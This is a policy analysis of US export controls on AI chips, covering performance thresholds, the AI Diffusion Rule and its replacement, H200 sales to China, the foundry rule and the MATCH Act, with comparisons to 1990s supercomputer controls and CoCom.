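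The rule can therefore treat cards built on the same silicon differently. Nvidia's L4, a small data-centre card, has a TPP of about 1,900 and a density of about 6.6, so it falls in the upper tier. Gaming cards with the same design are exempt because Nvidia sells them to gamers. The exclusion depends partly on how the manufacturer advertises the card, and a buyer can still put gaming cards in a data centre. But gaming cards generally have less memory and slower connections to each other, so they are poorly suited to large training runs.

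The limit of 4,800 almost immediately covered Nvidia's top gaming card, the RTX 4090, which was released in October 2022 and has a TPP of about 5,300. Exporters could use the same notification procedure for such chips as for lower-tier data-centre chips, but Nvidia also made a slightly slower version for China, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700. The RTX 4090's successor, the RTX 5090 of 2025, reaches about 6,700. BIS wrote that the exclusion was meant to keep the rule from covering more and more non-data-centre chips over time, but a fixed limit of 4,800 can't do that for long. In a few years it will probably cover mid-range gaming cards, which the public buys in large numbers.

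### The computer thresholds of the 1990s

The United States faced the same problem when it restricted supercomputers. In 1984 it agreed with Japan, the only other serious supplier, to control exports jointly. For seven years the two governments worked from a list of the ten or so fastest machines. In 1991 they replaced the list with a performance threshold of 195 Mtops (millions of theoretical operations per second). Ordinary products soon caught up. In 1993 an employee of Silicon Graphics, which made powerful desktop computers, complained to President Clinton that the company's workstations exceeded the supercomputer limit. The two governments raised the threshold to 1,500 Mtops in early 1994.

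The Clinton administration commissioned a study on whether any threshold still made sense. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) started from three premises: some important military or intelligence work must be impossible to do well without very fast computers, some hostile countries must have the skills to do that work, and the computers must have features that make them possible to control. If no threshold satisfies all three, the policy is no longer justified.

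They turned this into a test with a lower and an upper bound. The lower bound is the performance of the best computer that a hostile country can get anyway, by building it or by buying one that nobody can effectively track. A threshold below this burdens sellers and denies the buyer little. The upper bound is the performance of the least powerful computer adequate for the work that the policy is meant to prevent. If that computer runs at 7,000 Mtops for designing a certain weapon, a threshold above 7,000 leaves it uncontrolled.

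Computers are harder for officials to track if they are small, if the manufacturer has sold thousands of them, if dealers handle the sales, or if a low starting price widens the market. Machines that owners can upgrade themselves are especially hard to control, because a customer can buy a small, uncontrolled version and add processors later without the manufacturer knowing. Goodman and colleagues judged that a successful model of this kind can no longer be controlled about two years after its release, when many are in use and a second-hand market has formed.

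They put the lower bound for mid-1995 at 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops, so the legal threshold of 1,500 was already far too low to enforce. They found a group of military research tasks starting at about 7,000 Mtops and a group of battlefield uses, such as detailed weather forecasting and defence against anti-ship missiles, at about 10,000. That left room for a threshold between about 5,000 and 7,000, but only briefly, because they expected the lower bound to reach 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before 2000, above both groups of uses. They recommended a review at least once a year, noting that governments tended to put reviews off until industry pressure became intense.

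The government took much of this advice. According to a Georgia Tech catalogue entry, *Building on the Basics* provided much of the basis for the changes Clinton announced in October 1995. Those changes raised the threshold for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia to 7,000 Mtops. By 2002 it had reached 190,000, almost a thousand times the 1991 level.

The study is also relevant to attempts to get around a limit by combining weaker machines. India bought an American Cray supercomputer for weather forecasting in 1986, under conditions that kept other scientists from using it. Indian engineers then built their own supercomputer from Western processors that anyone could buy, and in 1992 introduced a machine with 64 processors. Ordinary workstations joined by a network were almost impossible to control, but their links were ten to a hundred times worse than those inside an integrated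 machine, so they did well only on problems that divide into nearly independent parts. Training a large model mostly does not divide this way, which gives chip controls an advantage over the old computer controls.

### Does the 1995 test fit AI chips?

The current American thresholds would fail this test if it were applied literally. China already makes a much faster chip than the H20, Huawei's Ascend 910C, which has a TPP of roughly 12,000 by Epoch AI's conversion. Del Sozzo and colleagues consider the H200 only marginally more powerful than the 910C. Gaming cards with a TPP above 5,000 are also small, widely sold and easy to resell. Either the Chinese chip or the gaming cards would be enough to put the lower bound above 4,800.

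However, the test assumes that one machine is enough. In 1995, a country could design a weapon with a single suitable supercomputer, but training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of chips, so the number of chips a buyer can get at each level of performance matters. A few hundred smuggled cards are not enough, and neither is a domestic chip that Huawei can make only in limited numbers. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite an estimate that Huawei's production capacity was 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025 and will fall to 2.2% in 2027. A threshold can therefore still restrict a rival that has built an equally good chip, until the rival can also produce that chip in bulk.

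The lower bound for AI chips should then be the performance at which a restricted country can get as many chips as it wants. By that standard, a threshold of 4,800 TPP currently looks enforceable for data-centre chips but doubtful for gaming cards. BIS partly accepted that quantity matters when it set the threshold in its remote access rule at 12 million TPP for a whole data centre, or about 760 H100s.

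### Fixed or rising thresholds

A fixed threshold becomes stricter relative to the best chips as chips improve. On the trend that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, a limit set at half the speed of a typical new data-centre chip would equal only a sixteenth of a typical new chip's speed after a little over four years.

A fixed limit may appeal to someone who wants to keep a rival behind, but it gets harder to enforce as it reaches cheaper and more common products. Eventually it also blocks sales of chips that the rival can make for itself in any quantity, and American companies lose business even though the limit no longer holds the rival back. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) concluded that fixed supercomputer thresholds were obsolete and that performance levels should be indexed instead, though the appendix did not speak for the main panel.

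The index could follow the frontier, for example by allowing exports of chips with up to a tenth of the TPP of the best one on sale. That would hold the relative gap between single chips steady, but the exported chips would keep getting better regardless of what the rival could make itself. Goodman and colleagues' lower bound suggests basing the index on what the buyer can already obtain. This would give the buyer less new capability, but it requires good intelligence about foreign factories, and the figures are easy to dispute when a large sale depends on them.

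A government worried about dangerous capabilities, no matter who has them, has more reason to keep the limit fixed. A cluster that could train a dangerous model this year can still do so next year, even if newer chips are much faster. Better training methods are even a reason to lower the limit over time, because they reduce the computing power needed to train such a model. Goodman and colleagues found a similar trend in the 1990s, when better software steadily reduced how powerful a computer a given task required. But a falling limit would soon cover products that millions of people own, so for this purpose it is more practical to limit large concentrations of chips than to keep tightening the limit on each chip.

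If the goal is to keep a rival behind, the best of these options seems to be a yearly review tied to the rival's actual supply, with gaming cards judged separately. The government should not announce a tightening long in advance. Companies asked BIS for more notice after the 2022 rule, and BIS replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile. Raising a limit gives buyers no reason to stockpile, so the government could announce the date early and let manufacturers plan for it.

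## Deciding which countries and companies may buy

After defining which chips to restrict, a government has to decide who may still buy them. American officials and legislators have used or proposed several methods since 2022, often in combination.

| Method | What it controls | Cost to buyers who pose no danger | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse named countries | Sales to those countries and to their companies abroad | Hospitals, universities and ordinary firms there lose access too | The country's companies get the chips through subsidiaries or middlemen |
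| Sort countries into tiers with caps | How much computing power each country can accumulate | Buyers go without once others have used up the cap | Chips leak out of countries that are still under their caps, or capped countries turn to other suppliers |
| Approve individual buyers | Which companies hold large stocks, and on what conditions | Audits and security spending, which big firms bear more easily | An approved buyer passes on chips or access |
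| Require licences where diversion is likely | Each sale in a few countries | Local firms wait for permission that foreign rivals may not need | Orders move to a neighbouring country that is not on the list |
| Serve domestic buyers first | The order of the queue | Foreign buyers wait during shortages | A rival gets the chips as soon as supply recovers |

### Refusing a country and its companies

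American chip controls began with a presumption that licences for exports to China would be denied. Since 2023, according to BIS, a company anywhere in the world has also needed a licence if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in a restricted country. Without this rule, a Chinese company could set up a subsidiary in Malaysia and order chips from there.

Refusal is easy to administer, because the seller mainly has to know the buyer's address and parent company. But it treats a Chinese hospital the same as a Chinese weapons laboratory, and the government learns little from it about sales elsewhere. In 2024 a Malaysian-owned company could buy any number of H100s without a licence, and no one had to tell the US government where the chips went next.

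### The AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, but eased this requirement for some buyers. *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), a guide by the law firm Gibson Dunn, divides countries under the rule into three tiers.

Tier 1 consisted of the United States and 18 allies: Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and twelve countries in western and northern Europe. Companies based in these places could buy chips for use there almost without restriction. Tier 3 consisted of the restricted countries, and BIS would continue to refuse exports to them. All other countries were in Tier 2, and each had a cap.

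The regulatory text, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), set each Tier 2 country's cap at a total of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so a country could license about 50,000 of them over the three years. Chips delivered before 2025 did not count. Once licensed sales reached the cap, BIS would refuse further applications. A government could have its cap raised by up to 100% if it gave the United States assurances, which the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described as aligning its export controls, clean energy and technology security with American policy. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) pointed out that chips below the control threshold, such as the H20, did not count toward the cap.

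In early 2025, 50,000 H100s provided a lot of computing power. At theoretical peak speed, they could do the training run for Grok 4 in about four months, though a country would have had to give all of them to one developer. But if the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, a leading run two years after Grok 4 will be 25 times as big, and the same chips would need more than eight years for it.

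*The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, makes a different argument that the cap shrinks. It calculates that a cap equal to 50,000 H100s allows only about 13,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300s. This overstates the loss, because each newer chip does more work and the cap limited total processing performance (TPP), not the number of chips. Some of the loss is real, however, because TPP uses a chip's best score at any precision. The cap allowed about 14,000 B300s, counted at their 4-bit score, but a developer training in 8-bit numbers would get the equivalent of only about 32,000 H100s from them.

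Small orders needed no licence and did not count towards the national cap. Each buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year this way, or about 1,700 H100s. The White House said that the overwhelming majority of orders were below this size, especially those from universities, medical institutions and research organisations. The rule counted a whole corporate group as one buyer, so a company could not multiply its allowance by creating subsidiaries. Thirty unrelated companies could still have bought as many chips in one year as the national cap allowed in three years. The rule addressed this through paperwork, requiring buyers to sign a certificate and sellers to tell BIS in advance about any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s.

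Large data centre operators could apply for advance approval. A company based in Tier 1 could become a "universal" approved operator and build in most of the world, but could put no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside Tier 1 and no more than 7% in any one Tier 2 country. A company with a million H100-equivalents could therefore put at most 70,000 in India, for example, and 250,000 in all Tier 2 countries together. An American company also had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States.

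Companies from Tier 2 could become "national" approved operators, but they needed a separate approval for each country. Their allowance grew every quarter, from about 40,000 H100s at the start of 2025 to 100,000 at the end of that year, 270,000 at the end of 2026 and 320,000 in 2027. According to Gibson Dunn, BIS chose these figures to keep these operators about twelve months behind the clusters needed for the most advanced models.

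None of these chips counted against the host country's cap, so the cap mainly limited buyers whom BIS had not vetted. By 2027, one approved operator could hold more than six times as many chips in a country as the cap allowed all unapproved buyers there combined. An approved operator had to meet American government standards for data security, stop depending on Chinese AI chips and networking equipment, and report twice a year on the chips it held. A national operator also had to list its customers and explain how it could verify that the chips had stayed in the country, for instance by measuring how long signals took to reach nearby servers. No approved operator could train a closed model above 10²⁶ FLOP outside Tier 1 without special permission.

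There is a reasonable case for this design when a government cannot inspect every data centre. CSIS interprets the caps as an admission that enforcement has limits, since fewer spare chips in the world means fewer can end up in China. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) strongly supported the rule, partly as a way to curb smuggling, and asked the new administration to keep and strengthen it.

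### The view from the importing countries

Tier 2 included most of the world, and its members had little in common. Switzerland, Israel, India and Singapore were in the same group as Yemen. So were Poland and the Baltic states, despite their close support for American security policy after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. According to Gibson Dunn, Washington grouped these countries together because it believed they had not yet adopted the controls on chips and computing power that Tier 1 countries had. If that was the reason, a country that adopted the controls should have been able to move up to Tier 1, but Rhodium Group noted that the rule contained no procedure for this, and a government could at most earn a doubled cap.

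Malaysia had the most to lose. Using figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis, CSIS reports that Malaysia's data centre capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3.5 gigawatts in 2027, with nearly half of that built for Nvidia's best chips. The 50,000 H100s allowed under the national cap would have drawn about 63 megawatts, not counting cooling, or around 4% of the capacity planned for such chips. Approved operators could have filled much of the rest, but a local owner with loans to repay could not easily leave a building empty while officials reviewed an application. CSIS expected such owners to lease their space to American cloud companies. India also had about 3 gigawatts planned, and a developer in Brazil had proposed a single campus of 4.75 gigawatts.

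The American company Oracle had a similar problem, because its planned $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia would probably have exceeded the 7% limit for any one country. One of its executives published a series of blog posts against the rule.

Defenders of the rule replied that more than three-quarters of the world's AI data centre capacity was already in Tier 1, and that few Tier 2 countries had ever been serious contenders in AI. CSIS answers that telling a country it was never going to win is different from forbidding it to try. A government that expects Washington to keep it a generation behind also has a practical reason to invest in other suppliers and in open-weight models, even if these are worse for now.

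Governments also worry about depending on permission that Washington can withdraw. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how, in June 2026, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone, and businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. The order concerned models rather than chips, and chips that a country already owns keep working after new sales stop. But a ministry planning ten years of investment has reason to ask whether it will be able to buy more chips later.

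The American concern is still reasonable. CSIS also reports that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, expected to lease 628 megawatts in Malaysia by 2027, about ten times the power the capped chips would have drawn. A country can host a lot of Chinese computing without breaking its own laws. The importing countries' complaint is strongest against a fixed list they cannot get off, and much weaker against a requirement to know who uses the chips.

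A few Tier 2 countries would have found advanced chips easier to buy. Buyers in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia already needed a licence for any advanced chip, and the small-order exception would have removed that requirement for most of them.

### What happened when BIS dropped the rule

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI diffusion rule. CSIS and Gibson Dunn both expected much of it to survive the change of president, but BIS dropped it in May and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). BIS took eighteen months to produce the replacement.

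Importing countries kept access without quotas, and Oracle and its competitors could build where power was cheap. Washington lost a way to see where the chips were accumulating, because BIS had planned to publish a running count of the TPP licensed to each country, according to its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Since no cap ever applied, the rule's supporters and critics have no evidence of whether caps would have reduced diversion or mostly pushed buyers towards other suppliers.

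The decision also left a gap in the older controls. The Jakarta Post's *US to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms outside China* (2026) traces the gap to the announcement of May 2025. The regulatory text suggests that it arose because BIS had rewritten the provision on Chinese-owned companies outside China when it wrote the Diffusion Rule. The new version listed only the lower tier of AI chips, presumably because the better ones would fall under the new worldwide requirement, which BIS then stopped enforcing.

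It became unclear whether a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia still needed a licence for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. At the end of May 2026, BIS issued guidance saying that it did. According to Quartz (2026), a spokesperson told reporters that the requirement had existed since 2023. Even if BIS was right about the law, a rule is a weak barrier if exporters can plausibly read it the other way for a year.

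### Licences for five countries and terms for one

In place of the tiers and caps, the rule of 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS says present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) counts about 45 countries to which exports now need a licence, whoever the buyer is. The rule also restricts chips for data centres, in any country, that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

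Most former Tier 2 countries are better off. Poland and Switzerland no longer face a cap, and India, which CSIS expected to suffer most after Malaysia, is not among the five. Those five countries may be worse off, particularly their small buyers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that BIS removed the small-order exception along with the rest of the Diffusion Rule. A Malaysian university that wants a few dozen H100s now needs a licence, which it would not have needed under the old rule. An exception for small orders would be easy to restore and would add little security risk, provided that BIS counted the orders.

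A licence lets officials examine each buyer, which a cap cannot do. But BIS has published no figure for how many chips each country may have, so a company planning a data centre in Johor can't tell in advance whether it will get them.

The requirement does not apply if the final recipient or user has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, as long as the seller reports the sale. A security argument for this exemption is that American courts can easily reach an American parent company. The exemption also gives American cloud companies an advantage. Microsoft can equip a data centre in Singapore without a licence, but a Singaporean or Japanese competitor needs one, even though Japan was in Tier 1. Nvidia said in July that the proposal could have "a material impact on our business", according to a Reuters report in The Standard.

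The United Arab Emirates received much better terms. In April 2025 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) recommended keeping cap-like limits on the UAE and Saudi Arabia because they could overtake the United States. In July 2026 the US government did nearly the opposite, approving the UAE government and certain companies to receive AI chips there without a licence. Other buyers in the UAE need a licence but can expect approval. The restrictions on renting to Chinese companies still apply to all these buyers.

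Among the reasons, BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) mentions the UAE's commitment to preventing diversion, its military partnership with the United States, and its promise to match its AI investments at home with investments in American data centres. Vetting named companies is sound if it assesses what they will do with the chips, but military help and investment are weak evidence of that. Malaysia's government could fairly conclude that access depends at least as much on what a country can offer the United States as on how well it guards its chips.

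### H20 and H200 sales to China

The rules for China have been the most erratic. The administration began requiring licences for the H20 in April 2025, then agreed in August to grant some, and Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from the sales. In December, President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the more powerful H200 and raised the government's share to 25%.

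The payments drew an immediate objection because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. They are also hard to justify as a safety measure. Paying the Treasury does not change what a buyer can do with the chips, and there was little reason to require a licence unless the chips were dangerous in that buyer's hands. The money also gives the government a financial reason to approve sales.

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the other conditions for case-by-case review of the H200 and similar chips in January. The exporter had to certify that the order would not delay deliveries to American customers or divert factory capacity from them. Total shipments of a chip to China could not exceed half of the seller's shipments of that chip to customers in the United States. The buyer had to screen its remote users, and an independent American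 laboratory had to test samples from every shipment to confirm the chips' performance.

The 50% limit keeps China from getting more of a given chip than the United States, but it isn't based on how many chips would be dangerous. A chip that sold very well in the United States gets a high export limit, so the rule could be loose in practice. Nearly 880,000 chips had been approved by May 2026. If most of them were H200s, which have the same TPP as the H100, China had permission to buy about seventeen times as much computing power as the Diffusion Rule's basic cap would have allowed India.

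The January terms covered only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. A Chinese company that wanted the same chips for a data centre in Malaysia still faced a presumption of denial, even though American officials could probably inspect a building there more easily than one in China.

The Chinese government also influenced whether the chips arrived. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, and officials then discouraged companies from buying it. In January 2026 Chinese customs officials reportedly told import agents that the H200 could not enter the country. Nvidia said in August that its revenue from selling to Chinese data centres was near zero. Eastland reports that in November Nvidia told investors it had stopped selling licensed H200s, though it made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three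 months to October. The American government loosened its policy to keep China buying American chips, but an export licence can only permit a sale, and the policy has had little success so far.

### American buyers first, and a role for Congress

The GAIN AI Act would have given American companies the chance to buy AI chips before sellers could offer them to China. Its sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, tried to attach it to the defence bill in 2025. Nvidia led a lobbying campaign against it with White House support, and Congress took it out. The January 2026 terms for the H200 adopted much of the same idea by requiring exporters to show that American orders come first.

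Priority of this kind helps American buyers in a shortage and does not harm them otherwise. It is a weak safety measure, because it delays foreign buyers only while chips are scarce and would let a careless American developer buy first. Enforcement also depends on sellers' reports of their own orders, which would omit customers who gave up waiting and never placed one.

Banks's newer bill is the AI Overwatch Act, which negotiators have agreed to attach to the pending defence bill. Its ban would cover Blackwell-class chips but not the H200, which is a generation older. The act would also give Congress a larger role in reviewing changes to the export rules, which the Commerce Department can now make on its own. According to The Standard, this could make it harder for a future administration to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's advanced chips.

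The history of the H20 and the H200 is a fair argument for such a review. In a single year the executive branch went from stopping sales of the weaker chip to approving sales of the stronger one in return for a payment. A committee that could object would at least make officials explain why. But the review would also slow down changes that ought to happen quickly. In the 1990s ordinary computers kept becoming powerful enough to exceed the supercomputer threshold. If each increase in the threshold had had to go through Congress, American companies might have spent years applying for licences to sell desktop workstations.

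## Bringing every supplier under the same limits

If the United States blocks a company from buying a chip, the company will look for another seller or try to get an equivalent chip made. Whether it succeeds depends largely on firms in Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan, several of which earn a lot of money in China, and on how much Chinese chipmakers can produce without them.

### Who makes an AI chip

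Nvidia and AMD design AI chips and send each design to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. The foundry prints circuits onto a silicon wafer and cuts the wafer into pieces called dies. The foundry or a specialist packaging firm then mounts the dies that do the arithmetic next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which usually come from another company.

| Stage | Main firms outside China | Chinese firms |
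|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD (United States) | Huawei, Cambricon, Baidu, Alibaba |
| Foundry | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea) | SMIC |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | CXMT, XMC |
| Lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands), Nikon and Canon (Japan) | No maker of advanced machines yet |
| Other chipmaking tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA (United States), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Naura, Hwatsing |

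Lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on chips, are the hardest part of the supply chain to replace. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML makes EUV machines. SMIC, China's leading foundry, has to use previous-generation deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and expose the same layer several times. Epoch AI reports that SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits about 224 million.

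SMIC's less mature process also spoils more dies. If defects fall at random over the wafer, the share of dies that work is roughly

Y = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the die. In Epoch AI's example, a factory where 70% of phone chips of 137 square millimetres work would get only 12% of AI dies of 800 square millimetres to work. This is probably why Huawei shrank the arithmetic dies from about 665 square millimetres in its Ascend 910C to about 400 in the Ascend 950. At the defect rate in the example, the change would roughly double the share that work, from 18% to 35%.

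### American law and foreign factories

The United States regulates most of these firms through the foreign direct product rule, under which it claims jurisdiction over foreign goods made with American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the rule only to particular combinations of goods, destinations and users. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added combinations for chipmaking machines. A Korean or Singaporean machine can now need an American licence just because it contains a chip that nobody could have made without American technology. BIS exempted machines shipped from the Netherlands and Japan, whose governments had their own controls.

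The same rule, issued on 2 December 2024, also controlled HBM sold separately. One of several reasons BIS gave was that the AI models this memory supports could make it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction. South Korean companies make most of the world's HBM, so the control depended on the American claim to jurisdiction over their factories.

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the last months of 2024, before the export control on it took effect. Each Ascend 910C needs eight stacks, so the stockpile was enough for well over a million chips. BIS had refused to announce its chip thresholds in advance because it feared this kind of buying. It needs to be just as careful about announcing controls on components, because one shipment of memory can keep a chip factory supplied for a year.

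### How Huawei got chips from TSMC

Huawei has been on the Entity List since 2019, and since 2020 TSMC has needed an American licence to make chips for it. According to Epoch AI, Huawei nonetheless bought roughly $500 million worth of TSMC's 7-nanometre wafers in 2024 through an intermediary company. (Nanometre figures are names for manufacturing generations, and smaller numbers mean denser circuits.) When analysts took apart an Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, they found arithmetic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, all companies based in countries that were trying to deny Huawei such parts.

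A foundry can have trouble telling what it is making. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) explained that contracts with customers may forbid the foundry from looking at the design file, and that the file does not always show how fast the finished chip will be. In 2023, BIS had told foundries to be suspicious of any chip with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more than 50 billion transistors, but chips with fewer transistors could still exceed the legal limits for AI chips. A customer could also order a die that looked harmless and send it to a separate packaging firm, which would build it into something more powerful.

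The January 2025 foundry rule therefore reversed the burden of proof. A foundry must presume that any logic chip (one that computes, as opposed to a memory chip) made at 16/14 nanometres or below is a controlled AI chip. The foundry always knows which process it is running, so the customer cannot mislead it about that. The foundry can avoid the presumption if BIS trusts the designer, or if the foundry itself or an approved packaging firm attests to the features of the finished chip, such as a low transistor count.

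BIS trusts two kinds of designer. "Approved" designers have applied to BIS, which has vetted them and put them on a public list. "Authorised" designers have their headquarters in Taiwan or in one of two groups of mostly allied countries, have no parent in a restricted country, and agree to give the foundry information that the foundry passes on to BIS. Since 13 April 2026 a designer has also had to apply for approval to count as authorised, and it loses that status 180 days after applying. A small company in an allied country can therefore keep using its foundry while it waits for BIS to decide, but only for those 180 days.

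This left Chinese designers a way to get chips made, because the foundry or packaging firm could still vouch for a chip whose designer BIS did not trust. A source in The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) said some Chinese designers of AI chips were still using TSMC's 7-nanometre process until November 2026. According to the National Law Review (2026), the rule of 19 November removed both kinds of attestation for designers located in, or owned from, the restricted countries, two wider groups of countries, or the five countries that BIS considers likely routes for diversion. The rule also requires a licence, whatever the destination, when a foundry or packaging firm ships an advanced chip for a designer that is neither approved nor authorised.

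Within a day or so, TSMC halted affected Chinese orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer gets a licence, according to the Straits Times. Chinese designers can generally still order older 28- and 40-nanometre chips without HBM or advanced packaging. TSMC is also checking customers' parent companies, major shareholders and shipping routes. These checks matter at least as much as the list of trusted designers, because Huawei made its 2024 purchase through a company that presented itself as an ordinary customer.

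The tighter rules have also affected many harmless products. TSMC makes phone processors for Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo, and Asianet Newsable's *TSMC, Samsung Reportedly Suspend Some Chip Deliveries To Chinese Customers* relays a report that the suspended deliveries include phone chips. An industry source expects Washington to license these but fears long delays. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) adds that TSMC has reportedly paused some orders from outside China while it checks them. Holland & Knight point out that Israeli designers cannot become authorised, so those without approval need a licence immediately. A faster approval process seems the obvious fix, since it would help these companies without giving Huawei anything.

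### Chipmaking machines and the MATCH Act

If the foundry rule works, Chinese designers will depend on SMIC, which depends on foreign machines. In 2019 the Dutch government, under heavy American pressure, blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China. Chinese chipmakers switched to DUV machines and bought more than $13 billion worth of them between 2024 and early 2026, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). More than 300 are thought to be running in Chinese factories, including those that make Huawei's AI chips.

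The Netherlands restricts exports of some DUV models. But ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that Dutch and Japanese companies may still service machines already in Chinese factories, even factories known to make advanced chips. American toolmakers are not allowed to do this. A government that regrets an earlier sale can restrict servicing to limit the use of the machines, because they need parts, software updates and skilled engineers for as long as they run.

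The MATCH Act, one of the three chip measures that negotiators have agreed to attach to the pending defence bill, would press allies to close these gaps. The administration would list the machines and factories concerned, then have until 150 days after enactment to negotiate equivalent controls with allied governments. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the Senate version allows up to 90 days more. If the talks fail, the Commerce Department would have to extend American controls to foreign machines that contain American technology. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* takes this to mean virtually every advanced tool in the world.

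Under the Senate's original text of the bill, Commerce would refuse licences to service machines in the listed Chinese factories. An amended version would still require licences for servicing but drop the policy of refusing them, according to *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure*. The act's effect could depend on this change, since the 300 machines are already in China. The amended version would still ban sales to SMIC and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC for factories that may not use American tools.

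The Dutch foreign minister said in Beijing on 25 November that the government wants the bill stopped, and the foreign ministry calls extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners", according to Freedom Bunker's *America’s China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026). Germany has also objected. ASML expects about 20% of its sales this year to come from China, down from 29% in 2025, and IO+ puts the Chinese sales at risk at up to $9 billion. IO+ also reports that new Chinese decrees let Beijing severely punish a foreign company for dropping a contract because of another country's sanctions, so ASML might be unable to obey both Washington and Beijing.

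European politicians also complain of a double standard, because Washington would stop Dutch machine sales while it licenses American companies to sell AI chips to China. A government could sensibly allow the chip sales and block the machine sales, because a chip adds only one chip's worth of compute and is outdated in a few years, while a lithography machine can make chips for much longer. But more people in The Hague would accept this argument if American companies were bearing a similar share of the cost, and if the US Treasury were not due a quarter of the revenue from the chip sales.

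CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* doubts that the United States can align other governments' controls in the way the act assumes. The Netherlands is open to some cooperation. It joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip supply chains, despite its worries about the bill, according to Tom's Hardware's *US secures Netherlands for Pax Silica alliance* (2026). The act's threat may even lead to an agreement before the deadline. But the Dutch government would still be in charge of inspecting Dutch exports, and it would have little enthusiasm for the job if it had been forced to agree.

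### Earlier supplier groups

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) restricted exports of Western technology to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. Its members, eventually 17, included Japan and most of NATO. They agreed on lists of restricted goods, and any member could veto another's request for an exception. CoCom had no treaty and no inspectors, so it relied on each government to police its own companies. In the early 1980s the Japanese firm Toshiba Machine and the Norwegian firm Kongsberg secretly supplied the Soviet Union with machine tools and controllers that could make quieter submarine propellers, and other governments learned of it only years later.

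A 1982 dispute is a closer parallel to the MATCH Act. President Reagan extended American controls to European companies that were using American technology to build equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain, France and other allies told their companies to honour the contracts, and Reagan lifted the measure after about five months. Washington had a legal theory and economic power over these firms, but their own governments backed them against it. ASML today depends more on American parts than most of those firms did, and no other company can supply a substitute for its machines, so both sides have more leverage than in 1982.

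CoCom ended when its members no longer saw a common enemy. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, has 42 members, including Russia but not China. They agree on control lists by consensus, but each government decides whether to license a sale, and the others cannot veto it. Since invading Ukraine, Russia has used the consensus rule to hold up additions to the lists. The United States and several allies have responded by adopting matching controls outside the group, which is a more promising way to control chip exports.

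The Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed after India's 1974 nuclear test, has lasted even though its 48 member governments include rivals such as the United States, Russia and China. When one member refuses to sell sensitive dual-use equipment, the others are expected to consult it before approving essentially the same sale, so a buyer cannot simply go from one supplier to the next. Large members have also obtained or claimed exceptions for friendly countries. The group granted India an exemption in 2008 at the United States' urging, and China has built more reactors for Pakistan, saying they are covered by an agreement made before it joined the group.

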